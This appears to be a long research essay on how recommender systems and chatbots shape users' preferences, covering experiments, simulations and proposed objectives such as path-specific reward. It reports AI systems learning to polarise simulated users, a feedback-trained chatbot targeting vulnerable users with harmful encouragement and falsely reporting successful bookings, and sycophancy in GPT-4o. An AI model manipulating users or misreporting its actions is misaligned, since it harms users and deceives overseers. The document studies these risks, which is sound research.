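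Warmth towards a party is an interest in Perry's sense. Together, the alternatives reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the change reversed two or three years of growth. Piccardi and colleagues, who had moved hostile political posts up or down on X for ten days, found a similar effect of 2.1 degrees.

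Stray and colleagues found significant effects on three of the ten outcomes they had planned to test: polarisation, time spent and users' experiences. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences. The alternatives had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. If none of ten independent outcomes had changed, at least one would appear significant by chance about 40% of the time, but three or more would do so only about 1% of the time. It is therefore unlikely that all three effects are due to chance, although any one of them might be.

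If people spend slightly more time on X when their feeds make them less hostile, a system that maximises time spent may gain nothing by making them angry. Critics often assume instead that platforms profit from hostility because hostile posts get more clicks.

Attitudes can change without the influence of a platform's ranking system. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, a field experiment published in 2025, researchers paid young American adults to follow online video creators matched to their interests and to answer quizzes. People who followed progressive-minded creators moved to the left on policy. The political mix of the other social media content they watched and read did not change significantly, so there is little sign that the platforms' algorithms responded to the new interest by showing them more of the same.

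### What simulated systems learn

None of these experiments tested whether training teaches a system to change people because doing so increases its reward. So far, researchers have mostly studied this question with simulated users. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a useful test that compares the real system with the same system trained in a world where its recommendations have no effect on what users prefer. If the real system would make a different recommendation in at least one situation, it is exploiting its influence over users.

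In one simulation, a recommender system shows a user thirty political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a point for every click. It trains on five kinds of user. The strongly left-wing user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Whenever she sees a right-wing post, her chance of clicking on left-wing posts tends to rise, up to a limit of 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, and centrists do not react.

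The system might show her posts that annoy her because this can increase her total clicks. Suppose each right-wing post multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.1, an illustrative figure. Thirty left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing posts followed by twenty-three left-wing ones would bring 0.7 + (23 × 0.75), or about 18. If right-wing posts had no effect on her, showing them would only lower the total.

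The system trained by Kasirzadeh and Evans learned this strategy from clicks alone. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the run finding out what they liked and the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing posts. After that it showed them mostly left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave centrists what they already liked. It used the same strategy on users other than the five it had trained on.

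The strategy didn't get many more clicks than a crude alternative, which chose posts at random for the first third of the run and then stuck with the source that had brought the most clicks per post. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated training kept leading to the polarising strategy even though the safer alternative did about as well. The result also suggests that, in this simulation, a designer could forbid the polarising strategy without losing many clicks.

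The simulation's result depends on the rule that people become more partisan when they see posts from the other side. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on an earlier experiment with real social media users, but the Meta study that reduced posts from like-minded sources in people's feeds found no effect on polarisation. If real users don't follow the rule, a system can't gain by exploiting it. Still, the simulation shows that a standard learning method can find such a weakness in users when one exists, without anyone describing it to the system.

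In a 2022 paper on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues built a more detailed model of the user. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, with content spread evenly around it. Users in the model start near 130° and gradually move towards preferences that they expect their feed to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues also made users choose less randomly when their preferences were near 80° or, especially, 270°, so a system could get more engagement from users with those preferences.

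With random recommendations, most users drifted towards 80°. A system trained for long-term engagement drove them to 270° instead. A system trained to maximise only the next response pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly.

Carroll and colleagues wanted platforms to be able to predict such shifts in preferences before releasing a new system. Platforms can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories, each recording what a user saw and chose over ten rounds. The model estimated the user's next preferences, a fixed rule turned that estimate into a predicted choice, and training adjusted the model to match the recorded choices. To forecast a new recommender's effects, the researchers had it offer some items, used the model to simulate the user's choice, added both to the history and repeated these steps.

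The model estimated preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the simulation's true rules, but the researchers had to assume they knew how preferences lead to choices. The estimates were still good when this assumption was somewhat wrong, but became worse when it was further off.

The researchers also tried to stop the system from shifting users' preferences so far. They trained it on the sum of three scores: how well its recommendations suited the user's current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had with random recommendations. The last two scores penalize shifting her preferences. The table gives the average totals when the researchers used the true rules for both training and scoring.

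| System | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the next response, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for the long term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained for the long term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term system got the most engagement, but with content that would have had almost no appeal to its users as they were at the start. The penalty fixed this, as expected, because training now rewarded the system for doing well on the other two scores. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it was almost 30%. A company that made money from engagement would have earned more with the system that looked only at the next response than with the penalized one.

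The penalty worked nearly as well when the system was trained on the learned model of users instead of the true rules. But for the long-term system without a penalty, the learned model gave a score of 1.28 by users' initial preferences, when the true score was −0.08. A platform that relied on such a model could underestimate how much a new system would change users' preferences.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that they designed the simulation so that a learning system would act on its incentive to influence people. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted or manipulative influence occurs in practice. Like the political simulation, theirs shows what a system can learn if people change in the way the researchers assumed.

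In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) rewarded simulated systems directly for making users' political beliefs more or less polarised. This tests what a designer might do on purpose. Sparr says it is not meant to prove that anyone was doing this or could do it with the methods of the time.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, ask whether users can protect themselves from having their opinions shifted by recommendations. In the simplest version of their model, when a user clicks on an item, her opinion moves to a weighted average of her original opinion, her present opinion and the item's position. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, her original opinion is 0, and every item is at 1. If she always clicks, her opinion settles at about 0.29. If she then stops clicking, each step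 reduces it to three-eighths of its previous value, so it soon returns almost to 0. They prove that users can limit the drift by clicking less often whenever their opinions have moved too far.

This is encouraging only if people return to their original opinions when the influence stops, which the model assumes. The experiment on X suggests they may not, because people keep following the accounts the algorithm introduced them to. In the version of the model with a social network, influence also reaches a user through friends who are still clicking.

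### What platforms' own data could show

Experiments on people have shown that recommendations can change ratings and some political attitudes, usually by a small amount. There is less evidence that they produce lasting desires for one kind of thing over another. In simulations, training has taught systems to exploit simulated users who change in simple, predictable ways, but this doesn't show that the same training would succeed with real people. Nobody has shown that a system in use has learned to do this. X's algorithm raised engagement and changed opinions, but it might promote conservative posts simply because users already respond to them more.

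A platform could test whether a recommender exploits its influence over what users want by giving new users one of two recommenders at random. Both would use the same data and methods, but the engineers would train one to maximise each immediate response and the other to maximise engagement over several months. New users suit the test better because existing users have already followed accounts and formed habits under the old system. If the long-term system exploits its influence, its users' preferences should move further than the other group's towards whatever brings the most engagement.

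The platform would also need to measure preferences independently of what each system shows. It could occasionally show both groups the same random selection of items. If Priya then clicks on more true crime than similar users in the other group, the explanation can't be that her app has learned to pick better examples. The platform could also ask users in surveys what they want to see, how they want to spend their time and whether they are glad of any change.

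A difference between the groups would still not show that the long-term system gained by changing people. Engineers would have to look for recommendations that lose clicks now and bring more later, like the right-wing posts in the political simulation, and check whether the later gain comes from users whose preferences have changed. They could also apply the test from Kasirzadeh and Evans by training a copy of the system on simulated users who respond realistically but never change. If the copy made the same recommendations, the original would not be exploiting its influence. The test's result would be only as accurate as the model of the users, which the platform could check against the random selections.

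To study how recommender systems change what people want, researchers would need records of every item the system showed, including items people ignored, and of how likely the system was to show each one. They would also need to know what the engineers trained the system to maximise and over what period. Outside researchers can use a browser extension to collect some of what people see, but they can't find out from it how a company trained its system.

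They also struggle to recruit enough people. A simple comparison needs about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, the size of the effect on political attitudes at X. It needs about 17,400 in each group to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, about the size of the change in polarisation that Stray and colleagues found. Their final survey received 3,739 responses, whereas the Chinese video platform has more than 400 million users a day.

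## Chatbots that make people want more of them

A recommender system chooses among existing videos and posts, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so training can change how warm it is, how much it flatters the user and how often it asks about her day. Any of these might make her want more conversations. If the chatbot is always available, she can satisfy that desire, much as Parfit's addict can always have another injection.

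Whether this benefits her depends partly on a distinction psychologists draw between wanting and liking. Liking is the pleasure someone gets from having a thing, and wanting is the motivation to get or keep it. People mostly pursue what they enjoy, so the two usually go together, but Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review evidence that they depend on different brain systems. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in certain brain regions never ate or drank voluntarily, yet they still showed the usual signs of pleasure when experimenters put something sweet in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without seeming to enjoy it more. Robinson and Berridge think that drugs can make this system more sensitive in vulnerable people, so that they want the drug more even if they don't enjoy it more.

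They write "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean this pull, because it need not be a conscious desire. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose and another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless, and often insisted they had tried both equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Heathwood would call this a merely behavioural desire and deny that satisfying it did them any good. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes this pull from ordinary wanting, which is the kind that desire theories usually count.

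A man may feel a pull to open a chatbot app whenever his phone buzzes and also sincerely want to talk to the chatbot. If he always gets his conversation but enjoys it less each week, and nothing else in his life improves, then he has gained only the satisfaction of that desire.

### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot's manner could separate wanting from liking. They used Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B and trained a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Adding it made the model act like a companion, with jokes, expressions of emotion, and claims to have had experiences. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They used five settings from −1 to +1, with the unaltered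 model at 0.

Their two trials had 3,534 British participants. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied the setting, whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model had access to summaries of earlier conversations. The other 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

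The table shows how much higher people in the main trial scored, on scales from 0 to 100, with a relationship-seeking model than with a relationship-avoiding one.

| Measure | Average difference | Change in the difference over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful the model was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change |
| Feeling that the model understood them | +10.3 | Fell |
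| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for earlier answers |

The friendly model's lead over the formal one in engagingness shrank, but only about half of that was because people grew tired of the friendly model. Its rating fell by 0.17 points a session, while the formal model's rose by 0.19. Sadness at the end of the week ("separation distress") rose in every group, and rose faster with friendlier settings. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model.

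A single session with the friendly model had no detectable effect on whether people intended to seek AI companionship a month later, so the intention seems to develop only through repeated conversations. Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at the moderately friendly +0.5 setting, and people liked the friendliest model less. The researchers scored the median model released in 2025 at about +0.3.

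Using a friendly model instead of a formal one for four weeks made no detectable difference to people's answers about depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. The confidence intervals extend to a benefit of at most 0.05 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.10 for social health, so a large benefit is unlikely. People felt slightly better right after talking to the friendly model, but this effect shrank over the month. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

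Kirk and colleagues also sorted individuals by whether their liking for the model and their separation distress rose or fell. For 23% of them, distress rose while liking fell, which the researchers regard as a sign that dependency was forming. They estimate that the friendly model produced this pattern in one extra person for every 23 who used it instead of the formal one. When they compared personal conversations with a friendly model to political conversations with a formal one, the figure was one in 11. But they sorted people only by the direction of each trend, so someone whose answers barely changed could still count as becoming dependent. The largest group, 45%, came to like the model more and became sadder to stop using it, as people do with many things they enjoy.

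The weakest part of the trial is its measure of wanting, a single question about sadness. A person can be sad that a holiday is over without wanting to book another. In a separate behavioural test, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or finish at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned them nothing extra, yet 44% did it. On average, though, people with a friendly model were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with a formal one, partly because many of those with the coldest model did so too.

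The model was also older and much smaller than leading chatbots, and the researchers paid people to have short conversations with it. Someone who chooses to spend hours a day with a newer chatbot might become more attached, or might get benefits that a ten-minute session can't provide.

### Whether the new desire did anyone any good

Suppose Martin, who had never thought of talking to a computer for company, uses the friendly model for four weeks and comes to want a conversation every evening. He enjoys these conversations less than he did at first, and he is as lonely as before. When the trial ends, he downloads a companion app and talks to it every night.

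On a theory that adds up satisfied desires, Martin gains something each night, and the total grows as long as he keeps the habit. Heathwood would first ask whether the conversations genuinely attract him, but his sadness at losing the model suggests that they do. If he had no app to turn to, his new desire would be frustrated, and on the same theory the trial would have harmed him. A company could therefore turn the harm into a benefit just by keeping its chatbot available. An antifrustrationist would agree that the trial harmed Martin if he had no app, but would say that having the app only brings him back to where he started.

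Barry would ask whether the chatbot helped Martin get anything he already wanted. Most lonely people want to be less lonely, and the trial measured loneliness and found no improvement. That result counts against the hope that AI companionship would satisfy desires people already have.

A hedonist need not count Martin's desire. She would count his enjoyment and his slightly better mood, subtract his sadness at parting, and ask what else he would have done with his evenings. The friendly model was still four points more engaging in the twentieth session, so she might find a small gain, though she would expect it to shrink. The trial is a less pure case than Parfit's drug, which gives no pleasure, because some of Martin's pleasure remained.

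On a theory that counts only global desires, the value of Martin's nightly satisfactions depends on whether he prefers a life that includes this habit. If he wishes he had never started, they count for nothing, but they may count if the chatbot has also made him glad of the habit. Kirk and colleagues asked people how likely they were to seek AI companionship, but the answers don't settle whether they were glad to have become people who would.

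### Training on simulated approval

Kirk and colleagues made their model friendly on purpose, which leaves open whether training a chatbot on its users' reactions would have a similar result. Williams, Carroll and colleagues reported an early test in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

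Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When it failed to book a ticket, it often told the user that it had succeeded, because users gave bad ratings when it reported an error.

In the best-known result, only 2% of the simulated users in therapy-style conversations approved of harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from what they revealed about themselves, and gave harmful encouragement only to them. It treated everyone else properly, so an average over all users would have looked reassuring. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with the user) often did not detect this behaviour.

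The remedies worked only partly. The researchers mixed in safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, but this had little effect on the therapy-style conversations. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying only to start talking users out of booking.

Most of these chatbots exploited desires that users already had. The test closest to creating a desire involved simulated users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users tried it. This resembles the influence incentive in Bob's case, where an early change in the person brings higher scores later. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the test was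 unrealistic, and none of their experiments involved real users.

### Training on real users' approval

A real case followed within months, when OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. It began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

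Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it after users in a small trial liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports from interviews with employees that these users were also more likely to come back daily.

The episode is good evidence that training on approval can make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic, although OpenAI changed several things at once. Such training may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence of it in models that had not yet been trained on approval, though another researcher did not find it in OpenAI's models at that stage. The episode also doesn't show that flattery gave people a new desire, since they may have come back simply because they liked the replies.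 Signs of attachment were clearer that August, when OpenAI introduced a less flattering model and some users felt they had lost a friend.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, ran a cleaner test on Meta's chatbot. Users could mark replies with a heart, and did so for about one in a thousand. The researchers trained one model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to this prediction. With real users, the version with the most weight got about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies, 28% more than the version with none. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. That version's helpfulness score fell by 16%.

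That training did not teach the chatbot to prolong conversations. Users often give a heart to a closing message, so the version that gave hearts the most weight used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, compared with 0.7% for the version that gave them none. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one that wasn't. Training on approval can therefore have a different effect from training on time spent, even though both use people's reactions.

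Another team at Meta did aim at engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained it mainly on annotators' judgements of which replies were more engaging, and used predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up to help select training examples. In week-long tests with real users, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users interacted with them.

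A week may be too short to tell whether such gains are good for anyone. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the friendly model had its largest lead in the first session, so a short test would have overstated how much people kept liking it. It would also have missed most of the rise in separation distress.

People may also approve of replies that serve them badly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones where it might distort a user's beliefs or take over decisions that depend on her values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. A model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless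 replies did not reliably give risky ones lower scores.

Some people had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it. One said "it wasn't me". Others consulted Claude before almost every action and worried about reaching their message limit. Sharma and colleagues could not establish that Claude had caused this dependence. People in a crisis may both rely on a chatbot more and be more grateful for its replies.

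These studies show that training on people's reactions changes chatbots, but they do not show that any chatbot in use has learned to raise its score by making people want more of it. Much of this training rewards one reply at a time and gives no credit if the user returns next month. However, companies also compare finished versions of a chatbot and keep the ones that people come back to. This resembles the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues studied, in which copying the most successful learners favoured behaviour that was rewarded only later. A company could therefore end up with a chatbot that makes people want more of it, even if every reward in training was immediate.

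In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But if OpenAI measured satisfaction by the preferences users end up with, a chatbot could also score well by giving them preferences it can easily satisfy. Martin might rate his companion app highly after a year whether it had helped with his loneliness or only taught him to want another conversation.

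## Which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve

A company that measures its users' satisfaction after a year judges the whole year by what they want at the end of it. It could instead go by what they wanted at the start, or by what they would want now if they had never used the chatbot. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, and agreeing would override what she asked for earlier. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might avoid the conflict by soothing her worries about her health until she was happy to eat badly.

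Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward with seven alternatives. Most keep the same sum and change only the set of preferences, θ, used to score each step. The table shows what each would lead a system to do over several steps. Conspiracy videos turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and nudges turn Diana into a keen exerciser. They share a column because their numbers are identical. Derek wants to be a poet. In the clickbait case, misleading headlines win clicks at first but destroy the user's trust.

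| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Changes Bob and Diana? | Makes Derek a poet? | Uses clickbait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Yes | No | On the last step |
| Final | Those the person has at the end | Yes | Yes, until the last step | No |
| Initial | Those the person had at the start | No | Yes | Yes |
| Natural-shift | Those the person would have had by then without the system | No | Yes | Yes |
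| Constrained | Those the person has at that step, but the system may not influence them | No | No | No |
| Myopic | Those the person has now, counting only the present step | No | Yes | Yes |
| Privileged | One set that the designer chooses | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| At least as good as inaction | Every set the person could come to have | No | No | No |

Only two of the objectives never turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, make Derek a poet or use clickbait, regardless of what the designer chooses, but both also leave Diana on her couch.

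### Final, initial and natural preferences

Final reward adds up the scores that the person at the end of the run would give to every step. The rationale is that people often judge better in hindsight. But once Bob has changed, his original objections don't count, so the system gains by changing him even in a run of one step. If it shows him a video, the new Bob scores that step at +100, and if it does nothing, the original Bob scores it at +10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate a reply after reading it. A chatbot can therefore get a good rating by flattering the reader or hiding information from her.

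Initial reward adds up the scores the person would give based on their starting preferences. It is meant to stop a system from gaining by changing preferences, since the new ones never count. This protects Bob if he starts with his original outlook. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will try to keep him one, and if he loses interest anyway, it will try to win him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a man who currently approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. It would encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking people again every few months may not help, because a person whose preferences the system has kept unchanged will give the same answers.

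Lock-in can even stop people from trying things. In a cooking game that Carroll and colleagues describe, a player at first enjoys only delivering finished dishes, but grows to enjoy handling onions as she does it more. A robot helper that serves her initial preferences has a reason to keep her away from the onions, even when putting one in the pot would improve her score.

Something similar can happen even when a system keeps updating its picture of the user. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. At each step, the assistant's picture of its user's values moves part of the way towards her current values, while its influence pulls her values back towards that picture. When conditions in society change, a strong pull can stop people from adapting in time. They may keep trusting an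 assistant that matches their values even though both they and the assistant are out of date. The model assumes that assistants pull people towards their past values, so it can't show how strong the pull is in reality.

Natural-shift reward is meant to prevent lock-in by following the changes that would have happened anyway. At each step, it averages the scores under every set of preferences the person might have had by then without the system, weighting each score by how likely she would have been to have those preferences. This leaves the cooking player free to discover onions if she would have done so without the robot.

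In the clickbait case, the user would have kept trusting the recommendations if there had been no clickbait, and a trusting user scores clickbait at 3 and ordinary news at 2. Natural-shift reward therefore counts 3 points for every misleading headline, even though the real user soon becomes disillusioned and gets nothing from them. Initial reward has the same flaw.

### Derek the reluctant poet

Carroll and colleagues adapted a case from Parfit. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't doing anything about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life and want to stop.

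Initial reward scores every step by Derek's original ambition to be a poet, so the assistant makes him one and keeps encouraging him for as long as the run lasts. Derek can't live as a poet without coming to hate it. He then scores each step at −10, but those scores don't count. Initial reward was supposed to remove any reason to change people's preferences, yet here it leads the system to change Derek's by making him a poet. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can construct cases like this that are arbitrarily bad for the person affected.

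Natural-shift reward favors the same policy, since Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had left him alone. Final reward has a stranger result, in which the assistant makes him a poet until the last step and then lets him give up. His old ambition returns, and he now approves of all the time he spent writing poems he didn't want to write.

Encouraging Derek to become a poet would not obviously be wrong. Like many artists, he wants to pursue his art even though he knows it may not make him happy, and a friend who pushed him to try might be doing him a favour. Encouraging him is harder to defend once he no longer wants to be a poet, because it then serves an ambition he has lost and goes against his present wishes.

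In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, so the outcome gets a perfect score of 0 under his initial preferences. It gets −5 under his new ones, because he is worried and keeps missing his target.

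### Forbidding influence, or requiring every self to agree

Constrained reward adds up real-time scores but considers only policies that leave the person's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system. This prevents influence, but it also prevents a language app from making its users fond of Italian films, even if they are delighted. Barry was neutral about creating desires and then satisfying them, whereas this rule forbids creating them. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues study, the only optimal policy under this rule is to do nothing.

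Myopic reward counts only the score for the present step. This removes the incentive to change Bob, but not the incentive to use clickbait. Myopic reward also fails with Derek, because he is still ambitious when the assistant first pushes him.

Privileged reward scores every step by one set of preferences that the designer considers right. For Bob, the designer might choose his original outlook, and for Diana, her energetic one. Carroll and colleagues also include in this category Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. They see nothing wrong with this objective if the designer chooses well, but that is difficult for a system that deals with millions of people in situations nobody foresaw. A system that serves one privileged set of preferences can also change the person into someone who lacks them, as happens if the designer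 privileges Derek's ambition.

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that avoids choosing between sets of preferences. A policy π is acceptable only if, for every θ that the person could come to have,

expected total score of π by θ ≥ expected total score of doing nothing by θ.

The system picks an acceptable policy that no other acceptable policy can beat on one set of preferences without doing worse on another. In the paper's example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the system can persuade Taylor to do either. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. Under this rule, the system doesn't have to compare one self's scores with another's, whereas real-time reward does so when it adds Bob's scores together.

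The rule's weakness is that it forbids an action if any preferences the person could have would rank it below doing nothing, even preferences that only a manipulative system would give him. Suppose the original Bob would score history documentaries at 15 and doing nothing at 10, while Bob as a conspiracy theorist would score documentaries at −120 and doing nothing at −100. The rule forbids the documentaries, even though showing them would never turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, expect the rule to recommend inaction in many real cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is very cautious, and say that if no action passes, designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

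Tomašev and colleagues summarise the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's view that a person whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of her past, present and expected future values, so that no single self has a veto. In Bob's case, over three steps, this favours leaving him alone only if his original preferences get more than about 65% of the weight, and this calculation can't determine whether they should get that much.

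### Ignoring reward gained by changing the user

Another approach changes how a system evaluates its actions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from the idea that a system should not use delicate parts of the world as a means to its goals. A part is delicate if it is hard to say how it ought to be and easy to do damage by deliberately changing it, as with a person's political beliefs. A path-specific objective counts the reward an action brings by every route except those that pass through the delicate part.

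To do this, the designer first chooses a default action and predicts how the delicate part would develop after it. The system then evaluates each real option by working out its effects on everything else, while holding the delicate part at the predicted values. If Z stands for the user's preferences and Z_default for what they would be after the default action, then

score of action a = expected reward if the system did a but Z were Z_default.

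In their simplest example, which doesn't involve preferences, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the robot could push him into a river. An ordinary learning system pushes him. With a path-specific objective that holds the person's position fixed, the robot calculates that the short path would still be blocked after a push, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path, because it adapts to changes in the delicate part, here the person's position, but doesn't try to cause them.

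The same method would keep Priya's video app from getting her hooked on true crime. If her tastes stayed the same, she would click on none of the true-crime videos and half of the cooking videos, so the app would keep suggesting cooking. If a friend got her interested in true crime, the app could start suggesting it.

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated readers' interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to win loyalty by giving good service. Interests drifted more slowly than with an ordinary recommender, and accuracy was barely lower. Some drift remained because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat.

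The objective removes a reason to change people, but the system may still change them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues say the objective is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but not if he fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, because the platform's algorithm moved people's political attitudes. If that was only a side effect of showing them engaging posts, removing the incentive to change their attitudes would not have prevented it.

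In practice, engineers also cannot measure by experiment alone how much of a system's reward comes through changes in the user over several steps, because the same action affects both her preferences and her circumstances, and these then affect each other. Engineers need a model of the user to separate the two, and the results depend on how good that model is.

### What would have happened anyway

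Natural-shift reward, path-specific objectives and penalties for shifting preferences all compare the user with a hypothetical version of herself, so someone has to decide how that version's preferences would develop. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines. The designer can predict how preferences would develop if a trusted policy ran the system, use a rule for how such preferences usually develop, or assume that they stay as they are. Even the random recommendations used as a baseline in the 2022 penalty experiment shifted users' tastes, so they were not neutral.

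Suppose Priya clicks on none of the true-crime videos an app shows her in January and half of those it shows her in June. The June figure would have been 10% without any video app, 30% with a feed of the newest videos, and 60% with a rival company's app. The app has raised her interest by 50 points compared with January, 40 compared with no app, and 20 compared with the newest-first feed, but lowered it by 10 compared with the rival. The rival's app may be the most realistic comparison, because many people who give up one app open another. But if every company used its rivals as the baseline, all of them could change people a great deal and none would count as responsible.

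What would have happened without the system can be a bad standard even when it is predicted perfectly. Suppose a man's gambling is getting worse and would keep getting worse without any help from an assistant. Natural-shift reward scores next year's help by the preferences of the heavier gambler he would have become, so it may favour finding him better odds. A penalty for moving him away from that future would count against helping him stop. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention fails in cases like addiction, where a person's existing path is harmful. They suggest that the right baseline varies, and that for an educational system it might be what a human tutor would have done. That seems sensible, but the designer is then choosing how people ought to be influenced, which the baseline was supposed to avoid.

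### Parallels with theories of well-being

Carroll and colleagues say that the right objective for a system depends on what is good for someone whose preferences change. Several of the objectives they discuss resemble theories of well-being that philosophers have used to deny that creating a desire and then satisfying it benefits anyone. The pairings that follow are an interpretation, and they match only roughly.

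Initial reward resembles the view that only present desires count, and it has the same problems with future desires. An assistant that served Joan's initial preferences would not order *The Song of Roland* before her hypnosis, even if it was certain that she would soon want it. Nor would it save for the old age of a young man who doesn't yet care about being old. But the problem of self-sacrifice doesn't apply to initial reward, because an assistant can help a mother give up her career for her son, if that is what she prefers, without implying that it is best for her.

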